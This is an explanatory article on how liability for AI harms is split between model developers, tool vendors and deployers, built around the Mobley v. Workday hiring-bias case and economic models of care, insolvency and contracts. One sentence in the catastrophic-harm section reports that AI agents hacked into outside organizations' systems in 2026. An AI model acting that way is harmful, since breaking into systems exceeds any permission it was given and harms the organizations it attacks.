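# Developer and Deployer Liability for AI Harms

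## Who are the developer and the deployer, and what is being divided between them?

Liability for AI harms is the body of law that determines who must guard against injuries involving artificial intelligence, who must answer for them in court, and who ultimately pays. It is hard partly because several companies are usually involved in one AI system. A *developer* builds an AI model or system, or supplies it to others. A *deployer* is a business or public body that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer screening applicants or a bank deciding on loans. When the system injures someone, the developer and the deployer can each blame the other.

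### From the model to the rejection

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen candidates with human-resources software from Workday, and that he was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, and is suing Workday, the tools' supplier, rather than the employers that used them. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and gives the employer a grade such as "strong," "fair" or "low." Employers can switch it on or off. These details come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which let applicants over 40 pursue the age claim together. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools make no hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must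 Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. A hearing on class-action status is scheduled for March 9, 2027, according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026).

Mobley's dispute involves a vendor and its customers. Some hiring tools have another company further up. The job site Indeed builds features such as Talent Scout, which automates parts of a recruiter's work, on OpenAI's models, and Indeed's chief revenue officer says in OpenAI's *How Indeed uses AI to help evolve the job search* (2026) that employers "remain the final decision-makers." An applicant who lost out through a tool of this kind would have three companies behind the rejection:

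- the model maker, which trained a general-purpose AI model (one able to do many tasks and to go into many products);
- the tool vendor, which turned that model into a hiring product;
- the employer, which used the product to choose among applicants.

This sequence is called the *value chain*, with the model maker upstream and the employer downstream. "Developer" can mean either the model maker or the tool vendor, and much confusion comes from not specifying which. Differences in terms between sources add to the confusion. The EU AI Act calls the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name a "provider," and Colorado's statute has its own definitions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model and "user" for the employer or bank at the end.

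Companies also don't always keep to one role. According to OpenAI, Indeed fine-tuned the version of GPT that it deployed, meaning it trained the model further on its own examples, so the tool vendor also helped develop the model. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, which makes it a deployer when it hires its own staff. OpenAI announced plans in September 2025 for a jobs platform that would match employers with candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Plans Jobs Platform, Certification Program for AI Roles* (2025). A lab that runs such a platform is both model maker and tool vendor. And when a lab offers its own chatbot to the public, no separate business deploys the model. California's suit against OpenAI concerns models and agents that OpenAI itself operates, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), so there is no second company to share the responsibility.

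### What each party knows and controls

A model maker knows the limits and failures that its own testing has found, but it usually does not know how a particular employer uses the model. It has some control by contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions in employment, housing, credit and several other areas without human review, and a customer that breaks the rules can lose access. But the employer is much better placed to know whether a recruiter really reviewed an application or just clicked through it. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) points out that even real review may come too late to matter much, since the screening tool influences which applications get attention and how the candidates look before a person opens the file.

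The tool vendor designs the scoring and decides what customers can adjust. The employer picks the vendor, turns features on and sets the criteria. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, find a mismatch here: vendors see little of how their tools perform in different workplaces, while employers often get a high-level summary of a system whose algorithms they cannot inspect. They also argue that bias can arise from the combination of parts. Suppose one component correctly records a two-year gap in an applicant's work history, a second marks the applicant down for it, and the employer has told the system to hide everyone below a certain score. If the gap was due to illness, the result may be disability discrimination, and no single component looks broken when tested alone. (Mobley's lawyers make an allegation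 along these lines, that Workday's software treats employment gaps as a proxy for disability.)

Companies in the chain also tend to see little of it beyond the parties they contract with, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the "accountability horizon."

The Workday litigation shows how this split in knowledge can make a case harder to prove. To show that a tool rejects older applicants more often, the plaintiffs need to know who applied and what happened to them. In May 2026 a magistrate judge declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. Meanwhile, some third parties that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed said the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. The judge also held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers had curated the data and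 used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes both rulings. In July the court added that the applicant data sits in separate, password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely opening. These rulings concern evidence in one case and don't decide who was at fault, but they suggest that the split in knowledge is real and can hurt the victim more than either company.

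Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only if the responsible party both knows of the risk and can control it. By that test, no company in a three-part hiring chain should bear all the blame. Reed and colleagues would keep the business at the end of the chain primarily responsible, but would also assess the firms above it by what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

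### Duties, damages and the final bill

Arguments about who is "responsible" often run together three separate things that the law divides.

*Regulatory duties* are instructions to do something, such as test a system or notify applicants, and a public authority enforces them, usually with fines. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates, but it puts no duties on vendors. An employer can break such a rule without injuring anyone, and a fine does not compensate a rejected applicant.

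*Civil liability* is what a defendant owes to the victim, who has to bring a claim and prove it. A company can comply with every regulatory duty and still lose such a case, unless a statute makes compliance a defense.

The *final cost* is what each party bears after the companies have settled up among themselves. A defendant that paid more than its share may have a claim for *contribution* against the others who were liable. A contract may include an *indemnity*, by which one party agrees to cover the other's liability. Insurance can also shift the loss to a company that had nothing to do with the AI system.

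Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, rely on this last stage when they treat developer and deployer as a single defendant in their study of mock jurors. They reason that both are likely to be corporations and can divide the risk by contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI could when Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on GPT-4. This is reasonable for Microsoft but less convincing for a 40-person company that clicks "accept" on a vendor's standard terms. A contract between two firms is also little help to a victim if the firm that took on the risk has no money.

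### Fault, and what happens when one party cannot pay

Most American law on injuries is tort law, which judges develop case by case and which varies by state. *Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. Proving causation requires showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection is direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury. *Strict liability* applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. Its main example is *product liability*, under which a commercial seller pays for injuries from a product that was defective at the time of sale. These definitions follow the Congressional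 Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

Neither doctrine fits a rejected applicant's claim well. Courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial loss, and a lost chance at a salary looks much like such a loss. Product liability depends on the product's condition at sale, a test that is awkward to apply when the vendor keeps updating the tool and the customer chooses the settings. Applicants therefore tend to sue under anti-discrimination statutes, often on a theory of *disparate impact*, which requires showing that a practice has unequal effects on a protected group, but not that those effects were intended. Tort law matters more for physical injury and property damage, and it also provides the standard rules for splitting an award.

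Under *comparative fault*, a judge or jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. If the victim was partly to blame, the victim's percentage comes off the award. The AI system gets no percentage because it is not a legal person and cannot owe money. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 199 American participants judged accidents involving generative AI, and 36% of them put some of the blame on the AI. They were then told that this was not allowed and had to reassign that blame. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting, some of the blame moved to the victim or to the person who had prompted the system. The participants were not real jurors, but in a real case any blame moved to the victim would reduce the victim's award.

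Once the percentages are fixed, another rule determines how much the victim can collect from each defendant. Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim may collect the whole award from any one liable defendant, which can seek contribution from the rest.

Take a victim with a $100,000 loss and no fault of their own. The developer is 30% at fault and the deployer 70%.

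| Collection rule | Can the deployer pay? | Victim collects | Developer's final cost | Deployer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Yes | $100,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Several | No | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several | Yes | $100,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several | No | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

If both companies can pay, each ends up bearing the same amount under either rule, assuming that contribution follows fault and ignoring legal fees. The results differ when the deployer is insolvent and has no assets. Under several liability, the victim collects $30,000 from the developer and bears the other $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays the full $100,000 and is left with a worthless $70,000 contribution claim against the deployer. The choice between the rules is therefore largely a choice about who bears the risk of a defendant's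 insolvency. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) explains that the rules also differ when the victim wins against only one of the two defendants. The victim then recovers full damages from that defendant under joint and several liability, but only that defendant's share under several liability.

Many states have adopted compromises. One version imposes joint and several liability only on a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. In the example, that defendant would be the deployer, which cannot pay, so the victim would again recover $30,000.

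### Routine and catastrophic harm

Mobley's alleged injury is an example of *routine harm*, which is recurring injury to individuals of a size that courts already handle. *Catastrophic harm* means mass casualties or very large damage from one event, such as an attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen that someone made with a model's help. Statutes set their own thresholds for what counts as catastrophic. The two kinds of harm differ in four ways that matter for liability.

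Size is the obvious one, and it needs to be measured per event, because routine harm can add up to a great deal. Workday told the court that its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, according to the blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. If one in a thousand of those rejections were unlawful and each cost the applicant $1,000, the total would be $1.1 billion. (The rate and the $1,000 are invented for illustration; nothing in the case establishes them.) But that total would be spread over about a million modest claims, few of which would bankrupt a defendant alone. If a single event instead caused a $10 billion loss, with the same 30/70 split as in the earlier example and a deployer that has $50 million, the victims would recover $3.05 billion under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the developer would owe the remaining $9.95 billion,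 which it might not have either.

The frequency of a harm matters because people learn from repetition. Insurers can price a harm that happens every week, and companies can correct for it. A catastrophe may have no earlier case to learn from.

The number of victims in one event affects whether courts can handle the claims. Claims from routine harms are spread over years, and many victims never sue, but a catastrophe produces all its claimants at once, and they compete for the same assets.

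Traceability is the least clear-cut of the four. An individual rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, which experts cited by Claims Journal give as one reason there have been so few lawsuits. Across thousands of applicants, statistics can reveal a pattern, and the court in Mobley's case accepted that common evidence could decide whether the tool had a disparate impact. A catastrophe would be obvious, but investigators would have only one event to study. An attacker might have used several models along with textbooks and accomplices, and the parties would then dispute how much any one model contributed. There may also be no deployer in the ordinary sense, only a criminal with an account, or an agent doing something nobody asked for. Smaller incidents have already happened. Nguyen and colleagues note that in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organizations'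 systems.

For routine harm, lawmakers have mostly focused on the deployer. The main federal employment discrimination statutes assume an employer that controls hiring from end to end, as Sharma and Molamohammadi point out, and New York City's audit law applies only to the employer. For catastrophic harm, statutes and bills mostly focus on the developer, the company that trained the model. Yet the same model may well be involved in both kinds of harm. Its developer knows the same things about how it fails whether the user is a recruiter or a terrorist, and has only a limited view of what either is doing. If knowledge and control justify holding a company responsible, it is not obvious why responsibility should shift from the deployer to the developer as the harm gets bigger.

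## Where should liability fall if the aim is to prevent harm?

Knowledge and control are reasons for blaming a company. The economic theory of liability mostly sets blame aside and compares legal rules by what they lead companies to do. On this view, the best rule leads companies to take every precaution that is worth its cost, and no others.

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi introduced the theory's best-known idea, the *cheapest cost avoider*, meaning the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for accidents, it will compare the cost of preventing one with the cost of letting it happen. Scholars who apply this idea to AI tend to identify the developer as that party, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). They also find that the business operating a system can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous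 and as the gap widens between what the developer and the operator know.

But the idea has a limiting assumption, which the economist Steven Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). It supposes that either party could prevent the accident alone, so that only one of them should bother. In an AI value chain, each company can often reduce the risk and neither can eliminate it. Shavell's more general model allows for this. The goal is to minimize

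*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*H*

where *x* is what one party spends on care, *y* is what the other spends, *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of an accident given both amounts, and *H* is the size of the loss. The last term is therefore the expected loss.

Minimizing the sum of care costs and expected accident losses is different from minimizing accidents. In an example from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002), an accident would cost 100. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability of an accident from 15% to 10%, which reduces expected losses by 5. High care costs another 3 but lowers the probability only to 8%, which reduces expected losses by another 2. Moderate care is best, even though it leaves a 10% chance of an accident.

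Shavell's two parties are an injurer and a victim. For AI, let *x* be the developer's spending and *y* the deployer's, and assume the victim can do nothing to avoid the harm. This is closer to the case Kornhauser and Revesz analyze, in which two firms dump waste at one landfill and someone else suffers when it leaks.

### A tool with 1,000 deployers

Suppose a developer supplies a tool to 1,000 deployers, each of which has a 10% chance of causing a stranger a $1m loss. (All the figures are invented.) Each deployer can audit its own use of the tool for $20,000, which cuts the chance to 4%. The developer can fix the tool for $5m, which cuts the chance to 5% for every deployer. Both precautions together cut it to 2%.

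| Precautions | Spending | Chance of loss per deployer | Expected losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100m | $100m |
| Audits only | $20m | 4% | $40m | $60m |
| Fix only | $5m | 5% | $50m | $55m |
| Both | $25m | 2% | $20m | $45m |

If only one party could act, it should be the developer, but the cheapest outcome requires both the developer and the deployer to act. For now, we assume that everyone can pay what they owe and that the companies cannot bargain with each other.

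If only the deployers are strictly liable, each one audits, because a $20,000 audit cuts its expected damages by $60,000. The developer owes nothing for accidents, so it has no reason to fix the tool, and the total is $60m. If only the developer is strictly liable, it fixes the tool, the deployers skip their audits, and the total is $55m.

Splitting the liability 50/50 also gives $55m. The developer still makes the fix. After that, an audit would reduce the chance of a loss from 5% to 2%, which is worth $30,000. The deployer would get only half of that benefit, $15,000, so it has no financial reason to pay $20,000 for the audit.

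A 70/30 split would make both precautions worthwhile. The deployer's 70% makes the audit worth $21,000 to it, and the developer's 30% makes the fix worth $6m. But this works only if the deployers' share is between two-thirds and three-quarters. If audits cost $25,000 instead, no split would work, because the deployers would need to bear at least 83% of the losses and the developer at least 25%, even though using both precautions would still be the cheapest outcome, at $50m. Kornhauser and Revesz find the same weakness in their landfill model. When two firms share strict liability, each pays for only part of the extra damage it causes, so both take too little care.

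The best precautions also depend on the number of deployers. The fix costs $5m however many there are, while the total cost of audits grows with each one. With fewer than 250 deployers, audits alone are the cheapest option. With more than 250, both precautions are worthwhile. If the law could hold only one party liable, it should be the deployers for a tool with fewer than 500 of them and the developer for a tool with more. This supports holding developers of general-purpose models liable, since those models have very many deployers, but the argument is much weaker for a niche hiring product.

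### Negligence, and what courts would have to know

A negligence standard on both parties can reach $45m, because each party does better by taking care when the others do. Suppose courts decide that reasonable care means the fix for the developer and an audit for each deployer. If the developer has made the fix, a deployer that skips its audit saves $20,000 but takes on a 5% chance of owing $1m, an expected cost of $50,000. If the deployers have done their audits, a developer that skips the fix saves $5m but faces $40m in expected damages.

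Kornhauser and Revesz prove a general version of this result for negligence with joint and several liability. If courts set the right standards and the defendants can pay, the only stable outcome is that both parties take proper care. The result can fail under several liability, because a careless deployer might pay only half of the harm that its carelessness added. The other half would be assigned to the developer, which owes nothing because it was careful. In the example, the deployer would pay only $15,000, so it would again skip the audit.

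The difficulty is how much the courts need to know. Under strict liability, Shavell explains, a court needs only to observe the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out how much care each party should have taken and observe how much each party took. In the example, a court would need:

- the cost of the fix and of an audit;
- the chance of a loss under all four combinations of precautions;
- evidence of whether the developer really made the fix, and whether the deployer's audit was a real one.

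The second item is probably the hardest. To learn that an audit cuts the chance of harm from 5% to 2%, someone has to compare audited and unaudited deployers of the fixed tool. The Workday plaintiffs had trouble getting evidence, which suggests how hard this could be. People may also disagree about whose failure caused a harm. In the mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues, one participant gave an AI system that leaked confidential information only a small share of the fault, reasoning that it was "up to the deployer to teach it that."

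When courts set the wrong standard, they change what companies do. If they require no audit, deployers don't do one. If they require a $30,000 audit that works no better than the $20,000 one, deployers comply and waste $10m in total. If they require a $60,000 audit, deployers are better off doing the $20,000 one and paying damages when something goes wrong. Shavell adds that when courts measure care imprecisely, companies tend to take too much care to avoid being found negligent.

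A mixed rule would give courts less to judge. Suppose the developer is strictly liable for every loss, except that a deployer that skipped its audit pays for its own losses. The deployers audit to avoid paying, the developer makes the fix because it pays for the losses that remain, and the total is again $45m. This adapts a rule that Shavell analyzes for injurers and victims, strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence. A court would not have to judge the fix, but it would still have to judge the audits, because getting both parties to take proper care requires a court to work out the right level for at least one of them.

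The mixed rule also deals better with the losses that remain when everyone has been careful. Even with both precautions in place, about 20 of the 1,000 deployers will cause a $1m loss. If both parties are liable only for negligence, those victims collect nothing. Neither company has to count these losses when it decides how widely to sell or use the tool, so the tool will be used too much. A deployer that gains $30,000 from the tool and spends $20,000 on an audit makes $10,000, although its use adds $20,000 in expected harm to other people. Under the mixed rule the developer pays for that harm, and the price of the tool will tend to reflect it. Tort systems have traditionally put such losses entirely on either the injurer or the victim, according to *Sharing Residual Liability*, which examines the case for dividing them.

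### When contracts correct a bad rule

The discussion so far applies to companies that cannot bargain with each other. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain easily and reliably will reach the efficient arrangement whichever of them the law holds liable.

Under strict liability on the deployers alone, which gave a total cost of $60m, each deployer audits and still expects to pay $40,000 in damages. The fix would cost $5m and halve those damages, saving the deployers $20m in total. The developer can make the fix and charge each customer $10,000 more, and everyone gains. Under strict liability on the developer alone, once the fix is made, each audit saves the developer $30,000 and costs the deployer $20,000, so the developer can offer a $25,000 discount to customers that audit. Either bargain brings the total cost to $45m.

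*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) derives a similar result for AI supply chains. The paper models one provider of a large language model and several competing firms that build on it. If a regulator moves part of a fixed amount of liability from the firms to the provider, the provider charges higher access fees, and safety spending and profits stay the same. Increasing the total amount of liability, however, raises safety spending if that spending can prevent most of the accidents. It can lower spending if many accidents would happen anyway, because the business becomes less profitable for the provider and the firms.

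This result seems to count against the view that it matters whom the law names, but it depends on the provider being able to check what each firm really spends on safety. When Tsoy makes the provider liable, the model assumes that the provider and each firm negotiate the firm's safety spending together with the fee. Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little in safety, because it invests before negotiating its fees and so captures only part of the value it creates. In the 1,000-deployer example, a developer that could capture only a fifth of its customers' $20m savings would earn $4m from a $5m fix and would not make it. The customers would be willing to pay for the fix as a group, but each negotiates separately.

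Contracts can fail for several other reasons.

**Hidden information.** The audit discount works only if the developer can tell a real audit from paperwork, and the higher price works only if customers believe that the fix does what the developer claims. Reed and colleagues give three reasons a business using AI may not know about a risk that arose upstream: the supplier keeps it confidential, the supplier doesn't know about it either, or it appears only when components from different suppliers interact. The parties to a contract can't accurately price the last two kinds of risk.

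**Bargaining power.** In Coase's argument, a stronger party takes more of the gains, but the precautions stay the same. This assumes that the parties actually negotiate. A small employer that accepts a vendor's standard terms may take on liability for defects it cannot see or fix, which gives the vendor less reason to fix them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) treats outsourcing risk and avoiding liability as ordinary business practices that shape who holds power in AI supply chains. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that companies selling AI legal services often limit their liability in their terms of service.

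**Losses to strangers.** Shavell distinguishes victims who are a firm's customers from victims who are not. Customers who can see that a product is risky will pay less for it, which gives the firm a reason to be careful even without liability. A rejected job applicant has bought nothing from the employer or the vendor. If neither company is liable, they have no accident costs to bargain over, and the total stays at $100m. In principle the applicants could pay employers to audit their software, but they are unlikely to.

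*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models minimum safety standards rather than liability, and suggests that putting duties on one layer alone can backfire. If a weak standard applies only to the firms that adapt a model, the model's maker can spend less on safety, knowing that those firms will have to make up the difference. In one numerical example, such a standard left two of three adapted products less safe than they would have been with no regulation. Standards on both layers avoided this. Tsoy's model shows no such effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to the form of the earlier model's cost function and its lack of competition among downstream firms. The backfiring result is better read as a possibility than as a forecast.

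### When the loss is larger than the company

Everything above also assumes that companies can pay. A party that cannot is called *judgment-proof*, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens deterrence. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since that is all they can lose. An electric utility with $100m might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and might also spend too little on safety.

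Suppose that an AI model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1tn catastrophe, an expected loss of $1bn. A $200m safeguard would halve the chance and so save $500m in expected losses. But the developer has only $50bn, so its expected payment under strict liability is $50m without the safeguard and $25m with it. The developer has no financial reason to spend $200m to save $25m, although the safeguard would leave society $300m better off in expectation. The developer may also release models that it should hold back. A release that brings in $100m looks profitable against a $50m expected payment, even though it exposes other people to $1bn in expected losses.

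Negligence does somewhat better in theory. A company that takes proper care escapes liability altogether under a negligence rule, whereas under strict liability proper care only lowers its chance of having to pay. Shavell shows that companies therefore start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence. In this example, a developer would need about $400bn in assets for the safeguard to be worth buying under strict liability, and about $200bn under negligence. A developer with $50bn would skip it under either rule.

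The advantage of negligence matters more for small companies and routine harm. If the developer of the 1,000-deployer tool were a start-up with $10m and strictly liable for all the losses, it would expect to owe $100m without the fix and $50m with it. Either amount would bankrupt it, so it would gain nothing from the fix. Under negligence, it could spend $5m on the fix, owe no damages and keep the other $5m. Such a company is realistic. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* argues that AI legal services have a classic judgment-proof problem because early-stage companies with limited funds often provide them.

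Insolvency also undermines the bargains that Coase had in mind, because companies can bargain only over the losses they expect to pay. Suppose the law holds only the deployers liable, and each has just $80,000 to lose. An audit then saves a deployer $4,800, and the fix saves all 1,000 deployers $4m altogether. Neither is worth its cost to the companies, however freely they negotiate. The total goes back to $100m, and the victims bear most of the losses.

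Kornhauser and Revesz show that making a richer company liable for the whole loss can strengthen or weaken its incentive to prevent harm, depending on how rich it is. Suppose a deployer has no assets, and a developer could take a precaution that would shrink a loss from $120bn to $80bn. If the accident happens, a developer with $200bn saves $40bn by having taken the precaution under joint and several liability, where it owes the whole loss, but only $20bn under several liability, where it owes a 50% share. Joint and several liability therefore gives it more reason to act. A developer with only $50bn would lose $50bn without the precaution and $40bn with it under several liability, but would lose everything either way under joint and several liability, so only several liability gives it a reason to act. They call this a "domino" effect, in which one party's insolvency leads the other to behave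 as if it were insolvent too.

Companies are unlikely to solve the problem by buying insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that they would never have borne. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that a government has to make insurance compulsory for judgment-proof companies, and cites strong evidence from environmental liability that the problem is real. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance improves incentives when insurers can observe how careful a company is, but can weaken them when insurers cannot. Minimum asset requirements can also shut out small firms whose work is worth its risks.

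The catastrophe example leaves out other incentives to prevent harm. A developer's managers care about their reputations and would presumably prefer to survive the catastrophe themselves. Still, the gap between $25m and $500m is large, and proposals such as Gabriel Weil's to make developers pay before a catastrophe happens start from it. A regulator could also order the developer to install the safeguard. Such an order doesn't depend on whether the developer could pay for a catastrophe, but the regulator has to know that the safeguard works and is worth $200m, and be able to enforce the order beforehand.

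## Who answers when an AI tool discriminates in hiring, lending or housing?

American anti-discrimination law puts the duty on whoever makes the decision about a person, which in an AI value chain usually means the deployer. Congress assigned that duty without considering who would be the cheapest cost avoider. A developer can be held liable only if a court can fit it into a category that Congress created for someone else, and how easily a court can do that differs between hiring, lending and housing.

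In hiring, the main federal statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (race, sex, religion and national origin), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. All three apply to employment agencies and to employers above a minimum size. They still apply when an employer buys a biased tool from a vendor. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* quotes a lawyer who warns companies to vet even vendors that advertise their products as bias-free, because the employer will be liable for the vendor's mistakes (Sellers, 2026).

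In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors. Federal regulations define a creditor as someone who regularly participates in credit decisions, which could conceivably include a company that supplies scores, but the lender is the obvious defendant. A lender that turns down an application must also give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, a duty that federal discrimination law doesn't impose on employers. "Your score was too low" does not count as a reason, so a lender that uses a vendor's model has to get usable explanations from the vendor.

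Housing law covers a wider range of defendants than hiring or lending law. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent to someone, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home, because of race or another protected trait. That wording does not limit who can commit the violation, so a plaintiff suing a tenant-screening company does not first have to show that the company is a kind of landlord.

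### Proving disparate impact without the data

Most claims about AI tools allege disparate impact, because a plaintiff can rarely show that anyone meant the software to discriminate. The plaintiff must first show a significant disparity between groups, identify a specific practice, and show that it caused the disparity.

Suppose an employer runs 2,000 applications through a ranking tool, half of them from people over 40. The tool rates 300 of the younger applicants and 200 of the older ones highly. The older group's success rate is two-thirds of the younger group's, and federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. The plaintiff must then show that the tool caused the gap. The older applicants may have applied for senior jobs with stricter requirements, or the employer may have told the software to favor recent graduates.

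If the plaintiff gets that far, the defendant can still win. Under Title VII, it can show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can respond by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Under the age statute, the defendant need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

Vendor secrecy can hinder the plaintiff at every stage. The plaintiff needs applicants' ages and scores to measure the gap. To tie the gap to the tool, the plaintiff needs to know which features each employer had turned on and what the algorithm did with an application. It is also hard to propose a less discriminatory version of a model without being able to run it.

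In its 2025 order on the age claim against Workday, the US District Court for the Northern District of California expected the data problem to be manageable. It noted that Workday's contracts let the company access customers' data under a court order, and suggested that graduation years could stand in for missing ages. A year later, a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs that data and found that this contract exception gave Workday no right to obtain it on demand. She did order Workday to produce demographic reports on its own workforce, though these cover only one employer out of thousands. Maatman and colleagues explain that she did so because Workday uses the same tools and the reports bear on what it knew about possible disparities.

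Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation, according to a summary of the company's November 10, 2026 filings in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If the company is right, an age-discrimination case has reached its fourth year without a statistical analysis of age.

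### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 and named no employer as a defendant. Although the statutes apply first to employers, suing the software supplier makes statistical sense. One rejection from each of 100 companies is almost no evidence against any of them, but if all 100 used the same software, the rejections can be counted together as evidence against its supplier.

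The number of rejections is suggestive evidence at best. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, roughly one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offer. Real applications are not independent, because someone whose résumé puts off one employer will probably put off the next. With this many applicants, some people will also get many rejections in a row by luck alone.

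Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. Workday's main defense to the second version was that the statutes don't cover software vendors. Lin rejected that defense in July, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). All three employment statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had already held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as running a benefits plan. Lin reasoned that screening applicants is such a function, whether the outside company uses staff or software.

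She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that buy it don't know it does this. The employers aren't liable for intentional discrimination because they didn't intend to discriminate. If the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable, even though the vendor plainly discriminated on purpose.

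Under this theory, a software maker is an employer's agent only if its software takes part in the decision rather than carrying out the employer's criteria by rote. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet is not its agent. Workday differed because, according to the complaint, its software recommends some candidates and rejects others. A rejection that reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, helped support that claim. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, points out that an employer's own "knockout" question, such as whether the applicant has a required license, would also be expected to produce a fast rejection. In that case, the software would have been working by rote.

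Mobley lost on several other points. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, since knowing about unequal effects is different from intending them. She also held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and Workday only screened him for them.

In May 2025, Lin let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI must also have either passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. The action excludes people screened only on criteria that the employer picked. Members don't have to show that they were qualified for the job, at least to seek an order changing the software,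 because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms.

Workday objected that, with 1.1 billion rejected applications in this period, the notice might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that this rough estimate ignored the limits on who could join, and that an allegation of widespread discrimination is no reason to keep the alleged victims uninformed. More than 15,000 people have joined so far.

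The next major ruling concerned California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the act did not protect people outside California who were applying for jobs elsewhere. On June 22, 2026, Lin held that it could apply to them, because the alleged misconduct took place at Workday's California headquarters. According to HR Dive, Workday had not disputed that it designed, trained and ran the tools there.

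A less noticed part of the same ruling may matter more for vendors. Workday argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Under California law, the vendor is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process. Applicants therefore do not have to win a case against each employer before winning one against their shared vendor.

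The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability claims. A class action would include everyone who fits its definition, without their having to sign up. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It argues that:

- the three disputed features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer chooses its own settings;
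- recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, so a court could decide whether Workday acted as an agent only job by job;
- for most of the 15,000 members, there is no evidence that the AI scored them at all;
- the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had a disputed feature on as from nearly 500 that did not.

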